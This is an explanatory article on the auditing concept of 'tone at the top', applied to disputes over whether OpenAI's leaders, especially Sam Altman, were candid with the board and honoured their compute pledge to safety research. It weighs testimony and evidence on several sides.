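# "Tone at the top" and the dispute over OpenAI leadership's commitment to safety

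## What "tone at the top" means and how it applies to OpenAI

Tone at the top is an auditors' term for the values that an organisation's senior leaders convey to staff through speeches and policies, and through which projects they fund, whom they promote and how they treat people who bring bad news. The idea comes from the study of accounting fraud. Since 2023, former directors and researchers of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have similarly argued in public that the company's safety problems begin with its leaders, above all its chief executive, Sam Altman.

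### Origins in the study of accounting fraud

Nobody seems to know who coined the phrase "tone at the top". Horton, in *Tone at the top*, dates its use in corporate governance to at least 1987, when the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987) published its recommendations. Most people call it the Treadway Commission, after its chairman James Treadway, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Its six members spent two years studying why companies publish false accounts and how to make this less common.

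A 1977 law already required public companies to keep accurate books and internal accounting controls, meaning routine checks such as comparing recorded assets with actual ones. Fraud continued, and the commission's study of 119 SEC actions brought between 1981 and 1986 found that managers had repeatedly overridden these checks. The checks mostly governed transactions that junior employees handled, and did little to stop people senior enough to order an exception.

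The commission therefore called the tone that top management sets "the most important factor" in honest financial reporting. It argued that a lax tone makes fraud more likely, however impressive the written rules are. It still wanted every public company to have a written code of conduct, with a channel for complaints and protection from reprisal for employees who complained. But it thought a code's effect depended mainly on the example set by the top officers and directors, and that the chief executive's attitude had the most influence on other senior managers.

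The commission called the setting in which all this happens the "control environment". It covers management's philosophy and operating style, the organisation's structure, and how leaders assign and enforce responsibility and manage personnel. The five accounting bodies that sponsored the commission, known together as COSO, made the idea part of their 1992 framework for internal control. In its 2013 guidance, COSO expects both boards and managers to set the tone through "directives, actions, and behavior". It also includes incentives and rewards in the control environment, and warns that managers who publish honourable standards but fail to live by them set a different tone from the one on paper.

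Enron is the standard example. In July 2000 the energy company issued a 64-page code, Enron's *Ethics* (2000), with chapters on conflicts of interest, compliance and the duty to report problems. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, signed a foreword about the company's reputation for "fairness and honesty". Enron told staff to learn every policy that affected their jobs and to take concerns to a supervisor, manager or company lawyer. Employees had to agree in writing to obey the code, according to the trade magazine Workforce. The CFA Institute's *The Enron Code of Ethics Handbook from July 2000* (2013) recounts that sixteen months after the code was issued, Enron was found to have overstated its earnings by several hundred million dollars. In 1999 Enron's directors had waived its conflict-of-interest rules so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did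 business with the company. For employees who knew about it, that waiver was better evidence of Enron's values than Lay's foreword.

### Definitions, and one test of the idea

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to companies that build the most advanced AI. It defines tone at the top as "top management's way to express" the values an organisation pursues and to "provide guidance to employees", wording taken from *Doing good by doing bad* (Ewelt-Knauer, Schwering and Winkelmann, 2022), a study of sales staff. It then explains the term as what senior leaders communicate about risk and safety, which is narrower than COSO's account. Taken strictly, that explanation would not cover a leader who cuts the testing budget without saying anything. COSO's broader meaning fits the dispute over OpenAI better, because much of that dispute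 concerns what its leaders did with money, time and contracts.

Ewelt-Knauer and colleagues surveyed sales employees in Germany about rule-breaking that improves both the employee's own results and the company's. They compared two influences from top management, corporate rules and pressure to perform, with the "tone at the bottom", meaning what an employee's immediate colleagues expect and how they behave. Corporate rules were associated with less rule-breaking, even under high pressure to perform, and the pressure had no direct effect. But the rules guided behaviour only as long as colleagues did not send the opposite signal.

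The study from which Campos and colleagues take their definition found that close colleagues can cancel the message from above. This is in tension with their stronger claim that tone at the top ultimately drives every aspect of an organisation's culture. The study is also limited because it relies on employees' survey answers and measures leaders' influence through rules and targets, without examining whether leaders follow their own rules. It makes it plausible that signals from leaders reach staff, but it doesn't establish how strongly they affect AI researchers, many of whom hold firm views on safety before they join.

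### Culture, structure and character

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how people in an organisation treat risk in their daily work. Leaders influence it but do not determine it alone. People several levels below senior management create and notice many of the risks, as Campos and colleagues point out, and they have reasons to pass on good news and hold back bad news. Leaders may therefore learn only a small fraction of what they need to know. In this way, a chief executive who cares a great deal about safety, and has never signalled otherwise, can still preside over a poor safety culture and make bad decisions.

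Governance structure is the formal arrangement of who decides, who checks, and who can overrule or dismiss whom. It can stay the same while tone changes. A board keeps its legal power to remove a chief executive who doesn't tell it the truth, but the dishonesty makes that power much less useful.

Tone at the top is also distinct from a leader's private character. In one experiment in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (2020), finance executives were willing to misreport earnings under a chief financial officer who was kind to employees, so warmth towards staff evidently does not guarantee honest accounts. Tone depends on conduct that staff could observe and draw conclusions from, so testimony about whether Altman is likeable counts for little by itself.

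### Scores for tone in published safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria. These frameworks are published policies on how a company identifies and limits catastrophic risks from its AI. One criterion is a strong "tone from the top", which a company meets with language that makes clear its commitment to managing those risks.

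| Score for "tone from the top" | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |

According to the appendix, OpenAI received 25% because its framework commits the company to safety but does not discuss the risks of AI or how the company should balance them against the benefits. OpenAI's other marks were much higher for structure than for culture. It scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees safety decisions and 90% for an internal group that advises management on them. It scored 25% for encouraging staff to speak up and 10% for risk culture, where the graders noted that it was moving away from safety drills. Its overall mark of 33% was the second highest of the 12, one point behind Anthropic and well above the median of 18%.

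This assessment covers only published documents, and Enron's code would have earned a high mark on the same test. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes. Their example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the customary report on a model's testing, after committing in its framework to share such results. xAI's score for tone was twice OpenAI's. The tone criterion carries less than 1% of the weight in a company's overall score.

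### OpenAI and the people in the dispute

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. It added a commercial arm in 2019, and Microsoft became the largest investor. In 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation and could dismiss its chief executive, which investors could not do. The board dismissed Altman that November, and he returned within days.

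Altman sat on that board, as did two other founders of OpenAI: Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outside directors included Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not a director but worked closely with Altman. Jan Leike and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 and publicly complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products".

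The press brought the language of tone into the dispute. In Fortune that month, Goldman (2024) wrote of the "top-down tone set by the CEO" in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*. She found it hard to imagine that this had no connection with the departures of senior safety and policy staff, though she wrote that Altman's direct part in them was unclear. Most of the critics use other words. The directors who dismissed Altman complained about his candour, Leike wrote about safety culture, and others have spoken of trust. Their complaints still follow the same pattern as the auditors' argument, that the conduct of a few people at the top explains what happens lower down.

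### The critics' argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the argument makes four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Leaders acted in a certain way. Documents or first-hand testimony can establish this: what Altman told the board, how much computing power safety researchers received, what departing employees had to sign. The evidence must also tie the act to a particular leader, because a large company does many things that its chief executive neither ordered nor knew about.
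2. Staff took the act as a sign that safety ranked below other aims, such as growth or speed. Messages from the time are better evidence than later recollection. Testimony from people who stayed matters as much as testimony from people who left, since those who resign in protest are the ones most likely to have read events that way.
3. Staff changed their behaviour as a result. A tester might stop raising objections, or a researcher might move to product work. Resignations are easy to count. Silence is harder to detect, and possibly more damaging.
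4. Safety suffered. Evidence here would be a test that OpenAI skipped, a fault that it missed or a harm to users, along with some reason to think that a different tone would have prevented it.

Critics can be right about an early step and wrong about a later one. A leader may mislead a board about something staff never hear of, which is a serious governance failure but does not set a tone for staff. Staff may also come to feel that safety has slipped for reasons unrelated to any signal from leaders. At OpenAI, Goldman writes, hundreds of people joined after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, often from product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had come from research and safety. An analyst she quotes thought some of the company's troubles were common to any start-up growing that fast. A defender of Altman could accept every fact about the company's changed priorities and attribute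 them to its growth. Critics could reply that leaders choose whom to hire and how fast to grow, but that would make their charge as much about strategy as about tone.

The last step is the hardest to establish, because the disasters that most worry OpenAI's critics have not happened. Auditors face a milder version of this problem, and the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting avoided it by claiming only that a lax tone makes fraud more likely. OpenAI's critics can similarly argue that its leaders have raised the risk of an accident. That argument depends more heavily on showing that staff changed how they worked, because that is how the leaders' conduct would raise the risk.

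Two invented chief executives, Hale and Orr, illustrate the argument. Hale praises safety in every speech, then cuts a model's testing from six weeks to one to launch before a rival. Orr dismisses safety talk as hand-wringing, but when a tester reports a fault, Orr delays the launch by two months and accepts the lost sales. Hale would do better if the two were judged by their published statements, but staff who watched both launches would probably trust Orr more, and COSO's account of tone would justify that trust.

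More facts could change either verdict. Hale may have had sound reasons to think that five more weeks of tests would find nothing, or that a limited release would reveal more than laboratory tests could. OpenAI defends iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems in steps and correcting faults found in use, on similar grounds. A quick launch therefore counts against a leader only alongside evidence of what the testers asked for and why the leader refused. Staff learn nothing about safety from Orr's delay if they believe that a chip shortage caused it. The scorn may also lead the next tester who finds a fault, and is unsure whether it is serious enough to mention, to keep quiet. Orr will then launch on time, unaware of a possible reason to delay.

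## Was Sam Altman candid with the board?

A board cannot oversee safety if the chief executive controls what it knows. Directors who believe a model has passed a safety review have no reason to ask for one. OpenAI's outside directors had jobs elsewhere and relied on Altman for much of their information.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely claims that it needs none, even if the model later proves safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume the facts, so his opinion helps establish what a board should expect of a chief executive, but not whether Altman fell short.

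### The dismissal and the return

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. The directors gave no example and made no complaint about safety.

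The board also removed Brockman as chairman and made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, and almost the whole staff threatened to follow him. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, at first without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director.

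### Toner's account

Toner said little in public about the reasons until May 2024, after OpenAI's investigation of the affair had ended. She then said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She gave five examples.

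| Toner's claim | Does it concern safety? | Reply or context |
|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Directors learned of it on Twitter. | Indirectly, since it was a decision to release a system to the public | Taylor and Summers said ChatGPT was a research project, built on a model already available for more than eight months |
| He did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. | No. It concerns a possible conflict of interest | OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name to save time, and that he had no financial interest in it. He gave up ownership by April 2024 |
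| On several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. | Yes, directly | Taylor pointed to an outside review, which found that product safety was not behind the dismissal |
| Two executives told directors that they could not trust him, spoke of "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots. | Indirectly. They also doubted that he should lead the company to artificial general intelligence | Toner said both executives later tried to play down what they had told the board |
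| He lied to other directors to push Toner off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed critical of OpenAI. | No. It concerns the board's independence | Sutskever later testified that her article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director |

Toner did not say which safety processes she meant, but she said the inaccuracies made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes were working. She also said that Altman could offer an innocent explanation for each incident, but that after years of such incidents, all four directors had stopped believing him, and he was their main source of information about the company.

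This kind of argument depends on how well each innocent explanation holds up. The one for ChatGPT is fairly good. One employee recalled that when colleagues bet on how many people would use it in the first week, nobody guessed more than 100,000. Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to mention. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness, but she agrees with Toner on this point.

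The startup fund is harder to explain as an oversight. Altman presumably knew that he owned it, and directors responsible for policing conflicts of interest would want to know too, even if he stood to gain nothing. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024.

### Sutskever's memos

Toner said the decision to dismiss Altman dated from when Sutskever confided his own worries to her. After some discussion, one of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it and a similar memo about Brockman to the three outside directors by disappearing email. He wanted Altman dismissed, and feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of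 them.

Musk's lawsuit forced Sutskever to explain how he had put the memo together. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said that "most or all" of the screenshots came from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then questioned him about the memo's claims. Sutskever had written that the start-up investor Y Combinator pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour, which Altman denies. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had also relied on Murati's word for a damaging claim about Brockman's previous job. He answered "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not spoken to the people he named.

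Counting Murati's complaints and Sutskever's memo as separate bodies of evidence therefore counts much of the same material twice. A screenshot of Altman's own words is still evidence whoever supplies it, though that person can leave out messages that would change its meaning. Sutskever also had some direct experience. He testified that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not say he had learned any facts that changed his view.

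Sutskever's motives were mixed. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Press accounts of his trial testimony differ on whether he spent about a year gathering evidence, as in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), or months, as in a CNN report carried by Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In both accounts, he had formed his opinion well before the board asked for proof. He still owned a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, which gave him a strong reason not to damage the company in court. But he also runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence.

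In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the memos in the New Yorker, along with notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their summary of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Tech Brew reported that Amodei had filled more than 200 pages and concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

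One of Amodei's grievances did concern safety. He had wanted OpenAI to promise to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely, and to help that rival instead. This was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival.

Amodei left OpenAI years before Murati took her screenshots to Sutskever, so his notes are the closest thing to independent support for Sutskever's memo. But he was not impartial. The memo says Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected those demands outright.

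### The testimony at trial

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, where the people involved in Altman's dismissal gave their accounts to a jury for the first time.

In a recorded deposition, Murati said Altman would tell "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was deceptive at times, set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. Toner, also on video, said the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" and had "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her testimony that the pattern related to his honesty and candour and to his resistance to the board's oversight.

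McCauley gave similar reasons and described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Unlike the others, she also testified that the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. Of all the evidence at the trial, this comes closest to the auditors' idea of tone at the top, because it describes conduct spreading from a leader to the people below. It would support the third step of the critics' argument, that staff changed their behaviour. However, McCauley was repeating what others had told the board, and executives who mislead each other are not necessarily neglecting safety.

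Altman denied the charge. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and he said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". Under cross-examination he conceded "a breakdown of trust" and "a big difference of opinion" with the directors. He said he was honest and trustworthy, and called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

This testimony led to no finding on whether Altman had misled the board, because the jury decided that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that verdict on 18 May 2026 in less than two hours. It was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal.

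### GPT-4 in India and the review of GPT-4 Turbo

Two incidents discussed at the trial involved the Deployment Safety Board, the internal body that OpenAI set up with Microsoft to review certain models before release. The incidents happened at different times and support different criticisms, but some press reports merge them into one story, in which Altman lied about the review of GPT-4 Turbo before a launch in India.

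OpenAI's partner Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described this at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model was very dangerous but thought the company needed to get into the habit of following its own procedures. By itself, the missed review is not evidence that Altman said anything untrue.

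Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who headed that department. Asked in the deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." She apparently did not name the model, since *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits the New Yorker with identifying it as GPT-4 Turbo.

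Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Murati's statement that Altman misreported the legal advice does not establish this. Sutskever had devoted a section of his memo to the episode, but he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through safety review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He had never asked Kwon about the episode.

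Murati's allegation is the most specific one of dishonesty about safety, and she testified under oath about what Altman told her directly. If she is right, a senior manager could not rely on his word about a safety check, which is evidence of the tone he set for staff. But he was speaking to an executive, not the board, so her testimony supports Toner's claim that directors were given misinformation only indirectly, by making it more believable. In testimony reported by Lopatto (2026), Toner said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so directors had reason to want accurate reports about a process that was still weak.

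### The case for Altman

Several people with no obvious wish to protect Altman have denied that he was dismissed over safety. Shear, who ran OpenAI during the crisis, wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors who dismissed Altman had appointed Shear, so he had a chance to ask them. Murati testified that her criticism was "completely management related." She wanted Altman to lead clearly and to stop undermining her. Her example was about a safety review, so the management and safety concerns overlap, but her testimony is not evidence that Altman was hostile to safety.

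The law firm WilmerHale conducted the fullest investigation. A committee of the new board hired it in December 2023, and its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because it was worried about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances. The firm also found that the board had acted within its powers but in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

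These findings weaken the popular story that directors dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous product, but they are much weaker evidence that he was candid. WilmerHale also concluded that the 17 November announcement "accurately recounted" the board's decision and its reasons, and the main reason given in that announcement was a lack of candour. The summary contains no finding on whether the complaints about ChatGPT, the startup fund or safety processes were true. Directors can also lose trust in a chief executive partly because he misinforms them about safety procedures, without believing that any particular product is unsafe.

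Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. OpenAI published only a summary (Fortune, 2024), and the New Yorker later reported that no full written report existed. The two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had reason to be suspicious, said he knew of nothing that made him doubt their independence.

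Taylor and Summers defended Altman again in May 2024, after Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist that they stood by his dismissal. The Decoder reported that the two former directors had accused Altman of fostering "a toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Summers replied that WilmerHale had considered ample evidence from both women and had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace him. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

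Their experience deserves weight because they dealt with him directly and had access to evidence the public lacks. But they are describing his behaviour towards a new board, just after the old one had dismissed him for a lack of candour. He had strong reason to be forthcoming, so his conduct in 2024 is weak evidence about what he told directors in 2022 and 2023.

### The employees' letter

Altman's defenders can also point to his support among employees. On 20 November 2023, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Taylor cited this support in his reply to Toner's interview.

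Toner gave three reasons to discount it. Staff heard that the company would collapse unless Altman returned at once with a new board. Many were about to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. She also said some were afraid because they had seen Altman retaliate against critics.

The danger to the company probably explains more of the staff's support for Altman than fear does. Fear can hardly account for 97% of the staff, and Toner did not claim that it did. Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and said at the trial that he had been trying to save OpenAI from destruction. Murati thought Altman was deceptive at times but wanted him to remain chief executive because the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Other employees could also have supported his return while distrusting him. The share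 sale gave them a financial reason to do so, and Microsoft's willingness to hire them made the threat to resign less risky.

The board had also given employees very little reason to side with it. It offered no examples of Altman's lack of candour, and even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, pressed directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied to the effect that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Staff who heard about that exchange would have had good reason to sign the employee letter even if they had no view on Altman's honesty.

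The letter is poor evidence of what Altman told directors, since most signers could not have known. It is better evidence of staff opinion. If his conduct had persuaded most employees by November 2023 that safety came second, and they had cared strongly about it, more than 25 would probably have withheld their names, even with money at stake.

### Should safety depend on one leader's honesty?

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the dispute about Altman's character is beside the point. On the day of the verdict, he argued in Fortune that Musk and Altman had each offered his personal stewardship as the guarantee of safe AI. "Good intentions are not a governance structure," he wrote. He wants companies to set safety policies through a documented process with expert advice and to make named senior officers responsible for carrying them out. He also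 thinks companies should audit their own compliance and report the results to an independent board committee.

OpenAI already had a structure meant to restrain its leader. In 2023 the nonprofit board used its formal power to dismiss Altman, but he was back as CEO within a week. Gadinis accepts this and uses it as evidence that a company's legal form cannot protect its mission from investors: "The capital won." But the board committee he proposes would face the same investors and staff. It would also depend on reports from the company's own managers, and Toner says the old board's trouble began with such reports.

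Capital may not be the whole explanation, either. The directors acted quickly, told almost nobody in advance and never made their evidence public. Sutskever blamed the rush on their inexperience. A board with verified evidence and a successor the staff trusted might have held out.

An outside auditor could give a board like OpenAI's in 2023 some of the independent information it lacked, because an auditor can examine a company's records without relying on the chief executive's account of them. How much this helped would depend largely on whether the auditor reported to the board or to the chief executive.

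## Did OpenAI's leaders give safety work what they promised?

Staff may never learn that a chief executive misled the board, but they feel the effects of a budget. Auditors can treat budgets as evidence of tone because equipment that goes to one team cannot go to another, so a budget shows what leaders chose when they could not have everything. COSO's guidance counts leaders' actions as well as their directives, and if leaders praise a team's work in public but turn down its requests, the team will probably judge their priorities by the refusals. A small budget doesn't prove indifference, though. Leaders may have doubted the team's plans, or every team may have been short of resources.

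The dispute at OpenAI was about compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips) used to train, run and study AI models. Researchers who want to learn how to control large models usually have to experiment on them, so a shortage of chips limits which questions they can study.

### Leike's resignation

Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May 2024. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership "about the company's core priorities for quite some time", and they had reached a breaking point, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). His best-known criticism was that safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products".

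In other posts, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, was sometimes "struggling for compute", and was finding its research harder to do. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and effects on society.

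Leike knew firsthand what resources the team had. But most heads of research want more resources for their own field, and a disagreement about priorities doesn't show that the leaders' priorities were wrong. Sutskever, who left the same week, wrote that he was "confident" OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. Leike's complaint about compute is easier to test than his complaint about culture, because OpenAI had made a public promise about compute.

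### The pledge and the refused requests

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike wrote at the time that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

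Four days after Leike's resignation posts, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it got far less than that in the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings, but leaders routinely rejected the team's requests.

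The team did publish one prominent paper, in December 2023, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. All the sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity they had already earned. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

In April 2026, the New Yorker found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

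The refused requests are in some ways better evidence of tone than the percentages, because a refusal is a decision that a team notices immediately. But to judge whether OpenAI treated safety worse than other work, we would also need to know how often it refused other teams. If it also refused most requests from product teams, the refusals would show a general shortage of chips.

### What would count as breaking the pledge?

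One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether it would receive 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. On the most natural reading, the pledge meant 20 units over four years, or 5 units a year if OpenAI spread it evenly. If the company left most of it to the end, it might have had to provide only 1 or 2 units in the first year. The table compares these readings with a case in which the team received 1 or 2 units that year.

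| Reading of the pledge | Units owed in the first year | If the team received 1 or 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20 | A clear breach, with at most a tenth of the promised amount |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5 | Well behind, with 20% to 40% of the year's share |
| 20% in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | On schedule |

The example treats the New Yorker's figure as a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but it could instead be a share of all the compute the company had later. If the total had tripled to 300 units, 1% to 2% would be 3 to 6 units, and the team might have received its even share. The age of the hardware would make that share worth less, because older chips generally do less work.

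The reported figures therefore suggest that OpenAI broke the pledge on its most generous reading and probably broke it on the middle one. They are consistent with the last reading, but OpenAI would then have had to provide most of what it pledged in the final year. A team receiving 1 or 2 units a year would have 3 to 6 after three years, and OpenAI would owe it 14 to 17 in the fourth. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months into the four years, and reassigned its roughly 25 members.

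Disbanding the Superalignment team made it impossible to give the team the rest of the compute, and removed the group with the most reason to insist on it. But OpenAI had promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment, and could still deliver it through other teams by July 2027. Outsiders would need a breakdown of OpenAI's compute by purpose to check whether it did.

On 1 August 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, and presented this as what it had said in July 2023. In the original announcement, OpenAI did say it expected many teams to contribute, but it promised the 20% for superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. Under Altman's version, OpenAI could count that existing work towards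 the 20%.

Altman's version could also be more generous, because it left out the words "secured to date". If OpenAI's compute had grown from 100 units to 300, 20% would be 60 units instead of 20. He may have been promising more compute for a much wider purpose. But a researcher who had joined to work on superintelligence could no longer tell from the pledge how much compute that work would get.

### Who refused the requests?

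Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice-president of research, told the team that its requests had been turned down, according to Kahn's sources. They said others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

McGrew and Murati were both senior enough to count as "the top" in the auditors' sense. But most of OpenAI's critics direct their complaints at Altman, and Kahn's sources did not describe him refusing a request. Murati's role also makes it harder to blame Altman alone, because she supplied much of the evidence that he was deceptive. Altman could presumably have overruled McGrew and Murati to honour such a prominent promise. To hold him responsible for the signal their refusals sent, critics would need to show that he knew of the refusals and chose not to reverse them, which is plausible but not established.

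The timing is also disputed. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. Sutskever never resumed work at OpenAI after that. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

These accounts are compatible, since a shortage can begin early and get worse. If it did begin early, it can't have started as a punishment for Sutskever's vote. Leaders would also have been giving the team too little within weeks or months of announcing the pledge, while one of OpenAI's founders was running the team. An early shortage would be better evidence of the company's ordinary priorities than one that began as revenge.

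OpenAI can't easily argue that superintelligence was too remote to deserve so many chips, because it had announced the team with a warning that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought fears about superintelligence were overblown. A company that agreed with them could reasonably have spent its compute elsewhere.

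### The leaders' reply and the new committee

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike the day after his posts. They thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work as its models became more capable. They also said that they did not yet know when future models would meet the company's safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios. Their reply did not address the missing compute.

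The two leaders offered a different view of what safety work should be. Kahn describes them as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Someone with this view could cut the Superalignment team's compute and still care about safety. But doing so would have been a change of plan, and OpenAI had not announced one before Leike complained.

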